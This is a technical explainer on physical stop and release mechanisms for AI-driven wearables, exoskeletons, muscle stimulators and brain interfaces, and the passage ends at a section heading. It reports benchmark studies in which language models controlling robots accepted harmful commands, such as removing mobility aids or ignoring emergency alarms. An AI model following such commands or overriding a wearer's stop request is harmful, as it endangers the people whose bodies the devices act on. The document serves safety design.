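# Physical Off Switches and Release Mechanisms for AI-Driven Wearables and Neural Interfaces

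## What a physical exit is and which devices need one

A physical exit lets a person stop a device's action on their body, and get free of the device, without relying on its software. Factory machines have long had something similar, the emergency stop button. Wearables, assistive robots and neural interfaces now need physical exits too, because some of them move or stimulate a person on instructions from a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers requests with new text or commands. The model's makers cannot predict every answer it will give.

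Human Operator, a small, recent case, moves the wearer's hand with pulses of electric current. The wearer sticks electrode pads to the wrist or forearm, puts on a head-mounted camera and says what they want to do. A vision-language model turns the request and the camera image into a short plan of finger and wrist movements. A controller board then switches relays that let the pulses through to the muscles, and the hand waves or plays a few piano notes. Min reports in *What if AI could move your hand?* that students at MIT built the prototype in 48 hours at MIT Media Lab's *Hard Mode* hackathon in March 2026. According to MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* page, the commands come over the internet from an Anthropic model, through the Claude API.

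Suppose the stimulator closes the wearer's fingers and keeps them closed, and the wearer wants it to stop immediately. *We gave AI a body*, the web page for the Human Operator project, lists five steps from voice to muscle, none of which is a stop. The parts list in the project's code repository includes electrodes, a microcontroller, relays, a stimulator and a camera, but no stop button. The wearer could peel off the pads with the other hand, and a shop-bought stimulator probably has a power switch. But a half-peeled pad can pass the same current through less skin, which stings, and a switch on a box across the table may be out of reach. This is understandable in a weekend prototype, but a product would need a better way to stop.

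The part that acts on the wearer is the actuator. An early edition of the emergency-stop standard from ISO, the international standards body, defined a machine actuator as a power mechanism that makes a machine move (ISO, 1996). Here the word also covers electrodes, since they turn a command into electrical stimulation. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) sends current through skin electrodes to make muscles contract. A mild current may feel like a light touch, and a strong one moves the limb involuntarily (Xiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Hand by Hand*). A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands. Motor BCIs are usually meant to let people with paralysis control external devices (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding*). Some BCIs also stimulate nerve tissue.

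Language models sometimes get these instructions wrong. Xiang and colleagues built a system in which GPT-4o steers a trainee's forearm through EMS in a flight simulator. When they checked the model's output on 6,747 one-second records of simulated flight, 6.8% failed. The guidance also arrived seconds late.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026), Ma, Jiang and colleagues had five language models write the control code for an elbow exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the arms. One man tested it. With the first code from three of the models, he could not finish three dumbbell curls because the device interfered with lowering his arm. In another task, one model's code produced strong, persistent force before he had grasped the bag he was supposed to lift. After one round of feedback, he could finish every task with every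 model's code, but when he dropped the bag in a later test, the device kept assisting. The software capped the torque at 9 newton-metres per elbow, about what a 3 kg weight exerts when held 30 cm from the joint. A healthy 20-year-old can resist that much torque, but a patient with weak arms may not be able to.

### Stop, release and removal

A stop ends the force or stimulation the device applies to the body. A release frees the body from the device's mechanical hold. Permanent removal takes the device off or out for good, so that it can no longer act on the person. A device can offer any one of these without the others.

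Cutting the power to an exoskeleton stops its motors, but the frame still encloses the wearer's arms. If the wearer opens a quick-release buckle while the motors are running, the half-loose frame may twist against an elbow before the arms come free. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) pads barely restrain the wearer, so stopping the stimulation is almost all that is needed to free them.

The 1996 ISO machine safety standard required an emergency stop to override every other function without impairing any means of releasing trapped people, and ISO (2015) kept the rule. If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, a stop that locks every joint halts the arm but also keeps the hand trapped.

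Release can also fail when the user needs help with it. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user with an impairment, or with an actuator in a hard-to-reach place, may depend on someone else to take the equipment off. A user in that position who lives alone can stop the device but can't remove it.

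A user can permanently remove a sleeve by taking it off, but removing an implant requires surgery. Permanent removal matters most when the manufacturer stops supporting the device. Mueller and colleagues list this loss of support among the serious risks of these systems, because users may have come to rely on a device that nobody now maintains.

### What "unconditional" means

An exit is unconditional if it does not depend on software state, network, password, payment, battery charge or anyone's consent. Stated like that, it is hard to check. A version that a tester can work with is this:

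> When the user operates the exit, it brings the energy reaching the body below a stated safe level *E* within time *T* and frees the body within time *R*, whatever the state of the software, the network, the user's account and the battery.

In symbols, let *s* be the state of the device when the user operates the exit, and let *e*(*s*, *t*) be the energy reaching the body *t* seconds later. The condition is that *e*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *E* for every *s* and every *t* ≥ *T*, until the user chooses to restart, and that the body is free by time *R* for every *s*. "Energy" here stands for torque in an exoskeleton, current or charge in a stimulator, and force and speed in a robot arm. For the sleeve, a maker might promise that the current will become too weak to feel within a tenth of a second, and that the user can remove the pads with one hand within five seconds. These numbers are only illustrative,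 but the condition can't be tested until some numbers are specified.

Because the condition applies "for every" state, a single state in which the exit fails is enough to refute the claim, however well the exit works on average. Three software conditions (running, frozen or hostile), two network conditions (up or down), two account conditions (valid or expired) and three battery levels (full, low or empty) already make 36 combinations. The real number of software states is far too large for anyone to try them all. The practical way to meet the condition is therefore to build the exit without software, so that the software's state cannot affect it.

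The definition covers software, network, account and battery, but not broken hardware, such as a relay whose contacts have welded shut, which needs its own precautions. The safe level *E* need not be zero, because a leg exoskeleton that goes limp in mid-step can drop its wearer. This is why the standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes stops that cut power at once from stops that brake first.

The law on ordinary machines already comes close to this. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode". A power or network failure must not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command, and resetting the stop control must not restart the machine. The regulation sets no value for *T* and requires only that the hazardous process stop as quickly as possible without creating additional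 risks. It exempts portable hand-held or hand-guided machines, and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Exits that depend on something

Most current ways to stop such a device work only under certain conditions. A stop button in a phone app needs a charged, unlocked and connected phone and a free hand, but the device may be moving the user's hand. A confirmation dialogue ("Are you sure you want to end this session?") adds a second step that the user may not be able to take, whereas ISO calls for a single human action to start an emergency stop. If the device has to check a licence on the maker's server before it accepts a command or opens a latch, the exit also depends on an unexpired subscription and on the maker still being in business.

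Voice commands are the most tempting option because many of the people who need these devices cannot press a button. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a very good version, built for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A language model in the cloud interprets the user's requests, but a detector on a laptop picks up the word "stop" and signals the arm's controller without going through the network or the model. The arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds.

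That is better than asking the model to stop, since a model can take seconds to answer. It still falls short of the condition above because it needs a working microphone, a charged laptop, and both the detector and the arm's control program running. The 210 milliseconds also exclude the time it takes to say "stop". Twenty successes out of twenty are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and the speakers were laboratory members, not wheelchair users. A voice stop like this is well worth having alongside a physical exit.

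Other research systems have similar arrangements. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) lets the wearer stop the stimulation by saying "EMS stop" or moving against it, but the system has to recognise the speech or movement. In Ma and colleagues' exoskeleton trials, an operator, not the wearer, started and ended each run. When the software detected a fault, it attempted to send the motors a zero-torque command, which could fail because the computer sending it might itself be at fault.

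### Devices by what they can do to the body

What an exit has to achieve depends on what the device can do to the person.

| What the device can do | Examples | What an exit means |
|---|---|---|
| Only sense | Brain-reading headset, muscle-sensing wristband | The user takes it off; there is no force to stop |
| Move an external machine | Robot arm, powered wheelchair | The machine halts without pinning the user, who can then get clear of it |
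| Move the body | Exoskeleton, EMS sleeve | The torque or current ends, and the straps or pads come off |
| Stimulate the nervous system from outside | Electrodes on the head that disturb balance or act on the brain | The current ends and the electrodes come off, with the person safe from a fall |
| Stimulate the nervous system from an implant | Electrodes in the brain or on a nerve | A control outside the body ends the stimulation; removal takes surgery |

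A sensing device is harmless in this respect only as long as nothing acts on its output. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), electrodes on the scalp record brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and a language model revises its text when the signal suggests that the reader is dissatisfied. The worst outcome of a wrong reading is a bad paragraph. *Brain-Language-Action (BLA) Models* (2026) combines the same kind of recording with a spoken or written instruction to produce a sequence of robot actions. The headset could be identical in both, so the class applies to the whole chain from sensor to actuator. A software update that connects a headset to a robot arm changes the exit that the user needs.

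External machines can come as close to the user as wearable devices do. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) shows a user choosing a mug by eye movement and an action by EEG, after which a robot arm brings the mug close to the user's face. The system is for people with severe paralysis who cannot speak, so they cannot rely on the usual fallbacks of pushing the arm away or shouting. Cutting off a machine's commands can also leave it moving. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), muscle signals steer a home robot, and a voice command stops the flow of gesture commands but does not remove power from the motors.

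Mueller and colleagues' paper is the best single guide to the full range of devices. It came out of a five-day seminar where 24 experts collected 118 challenges and grouped them into ten, although the published text lists thirteen, under technology, design, ethics and users. Their examples include wearable robotic limbs, electric bikes, and interfaces that make the wearer itch or lose their balance. They also describe a range of strength that cuts across the classes in the table, from prompts that leave the decision with the user to interventions that make resistance "difficult or impossible in the moment". The same EMS sleeve can do both, depending on the current. For the purpose of an exit, it therefore makes sense to classify a device by the strongest output its hardware can deliver, even if the software normally uses less.

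Mueller and colleagues want control to pass gradually between person and machine in normal use, but want the user to have full control immediately in an emergency, for instance through dedicated controls. They add that users must be able to discover easily that they have this power, so a hidden switch would not be enough. They also suggest a kill-switch for every such system as a "relatively easy first step". These are the views of invited specialists and come without measurements or time limits. "Relatively easy" seems right for a sleeve with a cable to unplug, but it is optimistic for an exoskeleton that is holding somebody up, and more so for an implant.

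They make that suggestion under the heading of a right to object. Their example is a device that moves office workers' hands away from the keyboard to enforce typing breaks, and they worry that an employer with a deadline could override the breaks. The wearer might need to get out of such a device even when it is working as its owner intends, so an "unconditional" exit must not depend on anyone's consent.

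## Tracing how a language model's output reaches the body

Whether a device has a physical exit depends on where a stop enters its control path, the chain of parts between the model's output and the body. Anyone can draw this path from the device's documentation, most easily by starting at the skin and working backwards. In an EMS sleeve, the electrodes get their current from a stimulator, which gets its settings from a controller. The controller gets its instructions from a program that has processed the language model's answer. An exoskeleton has motors and straps instead of electrodes, but the chain behind them looks much the same.

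A stop can act on any part of the chain, but the further from the body it acts, the more the device may still do afterwards.

| Part | What it does | What can carry on after a stop here |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Turns a request into a plan | Everything already planned |
| Planner | Breaks the plan into single movements | Movements already in the queue |
| Rule-based limits | Block or change movements outside fixed bounds | Movements that have already passed the check |
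| Controller | Turns each movement into timed signals | The last signal, if the hardware holds it |
| Power stage | Feeds current to the electrodes or motors | Momentum, stored charge, the weight of a frame |
| Electrodes or motors | Act on the body | Nothing, once they are off the body |

The drawing should also show where the power comes from. According to Hasomed's *Operation Manual RehaStim 2, RehaMove 2* (2016), the RehaStim 2, a medical muscle stimulator, runs for about 90 minutes on its internal battery, so pulling its mains plug does not stop it.

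Each stop also has its own path from the user to the part it acts on. A spoken stop may need a microphone, speech recognition, a program that reacts to the recognised word, a connection to the device, and firmware (software stored in the device) that carries out the command. If each of these five works 99 times out of 100 and they fail independently, the stop works about 95 times out of 100.

The last step is to cross out every part that runs software, including firmware. If a remaining stop lets the user cut power to the electrodes or motors, the device may have a physical exit, provided the user can also get free of it. If no such stop remains, the device has no physical exit, even if its software accepts stop commands.

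### Generative Muscle Stimulation from glasses to muscle

*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho et al.) describes a system that helps people use unfamiliar objects by moving their limbs through the right actions. In one example, a traveller in Germany cannot work out how to open a tilting window. She wears camera glasses and a Teslasuit, a full-body garment with electrodes and motion sensors, and asks the system aloud for help.

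Her request goes through three calls to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over the internet. The first call takes the request, the camera image and her location, and produces a short tutorial on opening the window. The second turns the tutorial into a sequence of body movements, given her current posture. The third selects matching stimulation patterns from a library of movements that EMS can produce.

A rule-based module with no language model then checks each instruction against a table of joint limits. It always blocks a 180-degree turn of the neck, and it blocks even a 10-degree turn if the neck is already at its limit. If a task needs 45 degrees of rotation and the wrist can manage only 14, the module assigns the other 31 to the elbow.

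The system reads out what it is about to move and waits for the wearer to agree before the suit delivers current through up to 80 channels, each a pair of electrodes. After each movement, the system takes a photo and GPT-4.1 selects the next step from the plan, repeating steps up to five times if necessary. The confirmation helps prevent unwanted movements from starting, but it cannot stop a movement that has begun.

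To measure what each module contributed, the researchers wrote expert instructions for 12 tasks and scored how far the system's instructions departed from them. A missing instruction added 6 points and a superfluous one added 1. The wrong joint, the wrong side of the body, and an angle beyond the joint's limit each added 2. The full system averaged 15.4 points, compared with 45.6 for GPT-4.1 with little more than a list of valid movements. Without the joint limits and related knowledge about the body, the system averaged 30.8.

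These averages mostly measure whether the help is complete, since the scoring penalizes leaving out a movement three times as heavily as bending a joint too far. A more useful result for safety is that only the two versions without the joint limits produced impossible angles. On these tasks, a fixed rule eliminated one kind of dangerous error. It does not prevent movements within the limits that the wearer does not want.

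The wearer can stop the stimulation by saying "EMS stop" or by moving against it. The system also halts a stimulation automatically if the joint has not moved noticeably for three seconds, then either skips that stimulation or ends the whole session, depending on a setting. All three stops rely on software. Moving against the stimulation requires motion sensors, a rule that compares the joint's direction with the instructed one, and enough strength to overcome the contraction. The automatic halt requires the same sensors and does not respond to requests.

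Ho and colleagues run the program that handles the wearer's commands as a separate process so that it stays available while the rest of the system is busy, a sensible precaution in case the planner hangs. But a stop command still has to pass through the suit's control software to reach the electrodes, and if that software crashes, all three stops may fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

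### What the user study tested

Twelve people, aged 25 on average, each tried six tasks with instructions that the researchers had generated in advance. In five of the tasks, the first set of instructions was deliberately wrong. For example, the stimulation might shake the left hand when the spray can was in the right. Ho and colleagues count 92% of all trials as successful, and 90% of those that began with wrong instructions. Participants worked around the mistake unaided in almost a third of the trials with errors, and in most of the others they told the system to try again.

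This suggests that people can notice a wrong movement, which any user-operated stop relies on, but it doesn't show that the stops work. To keep speech-recognition errors from interfering with the study, a researcher listened to the participants and pressed a key for each valid command, including "EMS stop". The researchers mention that users can say "EMS stop" when they detect an error, but don't report how long the command took to work or how often it failed.

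### Looking for a physical switch

The safety measures that Ho and colleagues list do not include a physical switch. The *Safety note* for the hardware they used, the Teslasuit, instructs users to unplug the suit's USB cables first and then take the suit off in any critical situation, including when software stops responding. Unplugging acts on the power supply, so it passes the crossing-out test.

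Unplugging the power bank is still a poor way for someone alone to stop the suit. Teslasuit's *Components & channel layout* shows the power bank in a pocket on the back of the jacket, with the sockets nearby. The wearer would have to find a cable behind their back, possibly with an arm that the suit is moving. Teslasuit also warns that wearers may need help taking the suit off, and it requires supervision during use.

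For the user study, the researchers replaced the suit with separate electrodes and a RehaStim stimulator from the German company Hasomed. Hasomed offers an optional Quick Stop button for the RehaStim 2. The button plugs into the side of the stimulator, and the user can fasten it to a handlebar or a wheelchair frame. Ho and colleagues do not say which version of the stimulator they used or whether they attached a button.

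A button within reach is much better than a cable behind the back, but it does not necessarily cut off stimulation physically. After someone presses the Quick Stop and unlocks it again, the RehaStim 2 is in pause mode, ready to resume where it left off. Its electronics have evidently stayed on, and firmware may well be handling the button. A circuit diagram or a test with frozen firmware would show whether the button depends on firmware.

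The study also shows why the drawing should include every branch. The participants had electrodes over 13 muscles, but a RehaStim 2 has eight channels, so a set-up like this may need a second stimulator, and a stop button on one would not stop the other. Some users may also be unable to press a button. Hasomed warns that people whose hands are secured to its arm trainer may be unable to stop the session, and it requires continuous assistance for them.

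### Four other control paths

*A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shoulder and elbow exoskeleton that GPT-4o configures. The table compares this system with the muscle-stimulation systems.

| System | What the model controls | Stops described | Do they pass through software? |
|---|---|---|---|
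| Ho and colleagues, assistance suit | Which joints move, and in what order | "EMS stop", moving against the current, automatic halt | Yes, all three |
| Human Operator, hand stimulation | Finger and wrist movements | None | No stop to trace |
| Xiang and colleagues, flight trainer | Corrections to the forearm | None, though the trainee can resist | Resisting does not, but it leaves the current on |
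| Chen and colleagues, arm exoskeleton | Sequence of actions, mode, stiffness, speed | Automatic switch to a yielding mode | Yes |

The relays in Human Operator are hardware switches, but software on the controller board, an Arduino, opens and closes them. If the Arduino froze while a relay was closed, the relay could stay closed with the current on. A wearer-operated switch in the wires between the stimulator and the pads would cut the current even if the Arduino froze. Human Operator's safety notice warns that EMS can be dangerous if misused.

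Xiang and colleagues designed the stimulation as a suggestion so that trainees would stay in charge. It nudges the forearm in the direction that would correct the error. A trainee who disagrees can hold the stick where it is, as long as the current is mild and the trainee has normal strength. In a trial with 36 beginners, some participants asked for better directional accuracy to avoid overcorrections. The abstract reports significantly shorter completion times, but the improvement did not differ significantly between trainees with and without the stimulation (p = 0.220).

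Chen and colleagues give the model much less freedom. GPT-4o chooses from a list of prepared actions and selects three binary settings: assist or yield, high or low stiffness, and fast or slow. Conventional control software does the rest and limits the joints to 30 or 70 degrees per second. A wrong answer can therefore select the wrong setting but cannot command an arbitrary torque, as it could in the elbow exoskeleton, where language models wrote the control code. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on 195 household items, most of its errors were cautious, such as handling a cereal box slowly.

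This exoskeleton's closest equivalent to a stop is an anomaly detector. A neural network is trained on sensor readings from a wearer moving freely, and then reconstructs the current readings. The anomaly score is the squared error, *s* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², where **x** is the actual set of readings and **x̂** is the reconstruction. When *s* exceeds 0.5, the exoskeleton yields to the wearer and the model makes a new plan. In the experiment, dropping a water bottle triggered this response.

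The detector was trained on data from two healthy men, so it is unclear how it would score a patient's tremor or spasm. In the yielding mode, the motors stay powered to offset the frame's weight and friction, so the wearer can move it with less than 0.7 newton-metres of torque. If the controller crashes, the yielding mode is lost, and Chen and colleagues describe no emergency stop.

In September 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles published an AI co-pilot for a brain-computer interface. It decodes brain activity recorded from the scalp and helps steer a cursor or robot arm towards the target it infers. A stop request sent as a brain signal would have to pass through the same software decoder.

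### Why the model should not judge a stop request

Using the language model to decide whether the user wants to stop has some appeal, because it can recognize "that's enough, thanks" as well as "stop" and may also have a camera image as input.

One objection to relying on a language model to handle stop requests is delay. Ho and colleagues found that generating instructions took an average of 23.6 seconds with three model calls and 7.2 seconds with one. Recognising a stop request is simpler than planning a movement, and a fast model running on the device could do it sooner. But even a two-second delay would let an exoskeleton joint moving at 70 degrees per second travel 140 degrees, roughly the full range of an elbow. This objection will weaken as models get faster, although a model reached over the internet will always need a connection.

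Speech is a harder problem. The assistance suit starts transcribing when it detects the wake word "EMS", but a person in pain is more likely to shout "stop!" or "ow!". A language model would handle this variety better than a fixed phrase does, but it would also have to distinguish the wearer from a bystander, and "stop" from "don't stop". It could miss a request to stop, or halt the device when the user hasn't asked. When the user is sitting at a table, an unrequested stop is usually less harmful than a missed request, so a stop detector should react to anything that resembles a request rather than weigh up what the user probably meant.

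The model can also misinterpret behaviour. One participant in the user study took deliberately meaningless elbow movements as a hint to look through the camera's viewfinder, and a model watching would have interpreted the response as cooperation with a sensible plan. The same mistake can affect both the plan and the judgement of a wearer's protest. In a demonstration with a pill bottle, the system treated a push-and-turn cap as a squeeze-and-turn one and repeated the wrong movement until the wearer intervened. If GPT-4.1 had been asked whether the wearer had good reason to object, it would have started from the same error about the cap.

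Finally, a model may follow instructions from someone other than the wearer. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave several highly rated language models commands that a robot might receive. Every model failed their tests. The harmful commands that models accepted included taking away people's mobility aids, which can deprive a wheelchair user of their only way to leave.

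Newer models do better, but they still often follow harmful instructions. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 in charge of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or changing the settings of a life-support machine. On average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. The models refused instructions to delay an emergency response or tamper with a device less often than openly destructive ones. Training on medical texts did not significantly improve safety overall, and a safety reminder in the prompt helped the worst models only modestly.

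Neither test involved a user trying to stop a device on their own body. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models, used GPT-5.4 to score the responses, and checked only 45 of them by hand. The exact percentages may not apply to a finished product. But a model that ignores an alarm because someone told it to might ignore a wearer's protest for the same reason. Even a failure rate a hundred times lower than 23.7% would still mean about one failure in every 400 attempts.

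### Where software stops belong

Software stops are still useful because they are quick and can do more than switch the device off. Teslasuit's *Safety*, a guide for programmers, describes a software flag, which it calls a "kill switch", that mutes every muscle channel in about 10 milliseconds. Finding a cable behind one's back takes seconds. The wearer of the assistance suit can also ask it to pause, slow down, or reduce the stimulation from a full contraction to a tingle. An exoskeleton that yields to the wearer still carries its own weight, while one without power may not. People are also likely to use a gentle stop earlier and more often than one that ends the session.

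This speed depends on the developer's program, however. In Teslasuit's published code, each cycle runs that program first and applies the flag afterwards, so a seven-second wait for a language model also delays the flag. Keeping model calls out of this loop avoids that delay. Teslasuit calls the switch "unbypassable", and the developer's program cannot override it, but the switch works only while the surrounding software is running. The framework also does not cap stimulation strength, leaving developers to set sensible limits.

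Teslasuit advises operators to test the flag at the start of every session and to have a hardware way to switch off the suit as well. Its *Haptics & EMS* lets programmers use a software stop when they test the suit, but tells a wearer who feels pain or dizziness to unplug the power bank. Hasomed (2017) likewise advertises a Stop field on the stimulator's screen and a separate emergency button.

The two kinds of stop can work together if each can only reduce the output. For a muscle stimulator, the current reaching the body would be

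*I* = *I*₀ × *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ × *s*

Here *I*₀ is the planned current. Each *g* is a software layer's setting between 0 and 1, so a layer can reduce or stop the current but cannot increase it. The user's physical switch, *s*, is either 0 or 1. When *s* is 0, no current flows, even if every software layer has frozen at 1. This holds only if the switch physically breaks the power path rather than changing another number in the program.

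The language model may propose movements and suggest a pause, but it should not be able to block a stop or restart the device after one. The planner prompts the user for confirmation and clears its queue if the user objects. Fixed rules limit joint angles, current and duration. The controller should handle spoken stops, resistance to a movement and requests to slow down, so that it can respond within milliseconds of recognition, without a model call. The user's unconditional stop belongs at the power stage, and the release belongs at the straps or pads. The user must be able to use the physical stop without first trying the gentler ones.

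## Choosing what a stop does: cutting power, supporting the body and releasing it

Cutting the power to a device on the body can injure someone. A paralysed person standing in a leg exoskeleton may fall when the motors go limp. A powered wheelchair may stop on a pedestrian crossing, and a hand that electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) has closed around a cup of hot tea will let go of it. Suddenly stopping some brain implants can also do harm. It may therefore seem wiser to let the device's software check first whether a stop is safe.

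The danger is real, but such a check would make the exit depend on software again, which a physical exit is supposed to avoid. A designer can avoid both problems by deciding in advance how the device should stop and building that behaviour into the hardware. For example, the knees of an exoskeleton can sink slowly instead of collapsing. The user's request then always takes effect, and the device ends up in a safe state, meaning one that does no unacceptable harm.

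### How often exoskeleton users fall

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists malfunctions that stop an exoskeleton or move it unintentionally among the device's risks, along with falls and premature battery failure. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* reproduces the list.

Published trials report few falls, partly because somebody or something was there to catch the wearer. All 15 studies in the review *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* took precautions such as an overhead tether or close guarding. In one of them, two participants fell a total of three times within six days of training because of programming errors in the exoskeleton, and a third fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. A larger review, *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, found falls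 in only one of 87 studies, but just 36 of the 87 gave any information on adverse effects. The study with falls is apparently the same one, although this review links two of the three participants' falls to crutches and only one's to programming.

More recently, *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* (Wright, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) followed 24 people with spinal cord injuries through 242 training sessions in the ABLE leg exoskeleton. Nobody fell, which is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one fall in about 80 sessions, or about two a year for someone who uses the device three times a week. A trained therapist supervised every session, so the result is weak evidence of how safe the device would be at home.

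Staying upright has its own risks. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* reports that two trial participants had exoskeleton-related fractures while first standing and stepping, without falling. The fractures may have been older, undiagnosed heel injuries. Whether they were old or new, a wearer with fragile bones may need to get the weight off their legs, which a stop that leaves them standing does not do.

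### The three stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power.

- **Category 0** cuts power to the actuators at once. The machine coasts, drops or goes limp.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

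According to Schneider Electric, the choice among the three stop categories for an ordinary stop depends on a risk assessment. ISO 13850 allows only category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, also excludes category 2 from any shutdown in a dangerous situation and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so they can still move. The controller typically holds a joint in place by correcting its position many times a second, and a bad sensor reading or a software fault can set the joint moving again when the user thinks the danger is over. This risk rules out letting an exoskeleton's motors hold the wearer up for as long as necessary. It also rules out the yielding mode in Chen and colleagues' arm exoskeleton, which keeps the motors powered.

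Category 1 also carries a risk, because its definitions differ on when to remove power. Schneider Electric's definition removes it "when the stop is achieved", whereas wenglor's removes it after a delay. A device built to Schneider Electric's wording could keep its motors powered indefinitely if a faulty joint never came to rest. A fixed delay prevents this. Makers of industrial motor drives already offer category 0 and category 1 stops as ready-made functions. According to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, "safe torque off" corresponds to category 0 and SS1-t to category 1. With SS1-t, where *t* stands for time, the drive can no longer produce torque once a set time has passed, whether or not the motor has stopped.

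A stop category describes only how a machine stops, while the emergency stop is the safety function that a person triggers. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure because it does not keep people away from the hazard. A wearer is exposed to the device throughout use, so limits on torque and current matter even when the stop works well.

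The emergency-stop standard offers little help with the harder part of the design. Under an earlier edition, ISO (2006), an emergency stop may include braking, reversing or disconnecting, but the scope excludes these functions. The designer of a body-worn device has to decide how to handle them based on the device and the person wearing it.

### Choosing a safe state

The safe state depends on what the user is doing. A leg exoskeleton that goes limp is harmless to a seated user but dangerous to a standing one. A simple hardware circuit cannot distinguish every situation, so it may have to respond the same way in several of them.

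One way to choose is to list the possible stop behaviours and the situations in which someone might need them. Let *H*(*a*, *p*) be the harm that behaviour *a* would do in situation *p*. The designer then picks the behaviour whose worst case is least bad:

*a*\* = the *a* that minimises max over *p* of *H*(*a*, *p*)

The worst case is a better guide than the average because people press a stop button when something is already going wrong, and they may be off balance or halfway through a step. The harm values will be rough judgements, but ranking them as minor, serious or fatal is often enough. If every stop behaviour has an unacceptable worst case, the designer has to change the device or rule out the situation, for instance by not offering a stair-climbing mode to people who live alone.

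The table applies this to five kinds of device. Its entries are based on gravity, momentum and the user's strength, and a maker would have to test them on the actual product.

| Device and situation | What an instant power cut can do | What a stop should do | How the user gets free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMS sleeve, empty hand | Very little; the muscles relax | Cut the current at once | Pull off the sleeve or pads |
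| EMS sleeve, hand holding a hot drink | Spill the drink | Cut the current at once; use a lidded cup | Same |
| Arm exoskeleton, arm raised | Drop the arm and the frame | Cut motor power while springs or dampers let the arm sink | Open the straps and lift the arm out |
| Leg exoskeleton, sitting | Very little | Cut motor power at once | Open the straps |
| Leg exoskeleton, standing on level ground | Cause a fall | Lower the wearer slowly, or lock the knees | Sit down first, then open the straps |
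| Leg exoskeleton, on stairs | Cause a fall down the stairs | Lock the knees while the wearer holds the rail | Get off the stairs with a companion's help |
| Powered wheelchair, moving | Jolt the user forward, or let the chair roll on a slope | Brake smoothly, then hold the wheels | Release the brakes so that someone can push |
| Feeding robot, spoon at the mouth | Drop the arm, or leave the spoon in the mouth | Halt, then let a spring draw the spoon back | Turn away, or push the arm aside |

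For the EMS sleeve, an immediate cut is better even when the wearer is holding a hot drink. Reducing the current gradually would give a wearer with normal strength a moment to tighten their own grip, but it would not help someone whose hand is paralysed, and it would prolong a painful cramp. The risk from the drink is better handled separately.

A wheelchair travelling at 6 km/h covers about 80 cm if it brakes evenly to a halt in one second. Stopping much faster could throw a user with weak trunk muscles out of the seat. On a crossing, the chair is still in danger after a perfect stop, so somebody must be able to move it again quickly. Many powered wheelchairs have levers that disengage the motors for pushing, but these are usually low, near the wheels, where the user can't reach them. The risks are greater for a chair that climbs stairs. RAPS (2015), an association of regulatory specialists,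 notes that FDA cited falls down a flight of stairs and users becoming trapped as reasons for regulating such chairs as moderate-risk devices.

Someone walking in a leg exoskeleton can also be caught partway across a road, even if the device keeps working. The review *Knowledge Gaps in Biophysical Changes After Powered Robotic Exoskeleton Walking* reports that a person needs to walk at 0.49 metres per second to cross at traffic lights, while people with complete spinal cord injuries average 0.26 metres per second in an exoskeleton. On a 10-metre crossing timed for the faster speed, the average wearer would be about halfway across when the time ran out. If the exoskeleton stopped there, sinking to the ground and standing with locked knees would both be poor outcomes, so the only good precaution is to have a companion.

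Different joints of the same device can also behave differently without power. *A Tendon-Driven Wrist Abduction-Adduction Joint Improves Performance* (Khan, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an arm exoskeleton that has emergency stops for both the wearer and the experimenter. Its elbow uses a worm gear, which often cannot turn backwards under load, so the forearm would probably stay up after a power cut. At the wrist, a motor pulls a cable one way and a spring pulls the other way, so the spring turns the hand if the motor stops pulling.

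That turn matters if the hand is holding a cup. Eight people without disabilities used the device for a drinking task. They spilled in 56% of trials with the wrist locked, but in 3% when the wrist could move to keep the cup level. An emergency stop during a drink would stop this levelling and might also tip the cup. The designer could add a damper to slow the spring or a brake to hold the wrist. A brake would keep the cup steadier but make it harder to free the hand.

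### Lock the knees or lower the wearer

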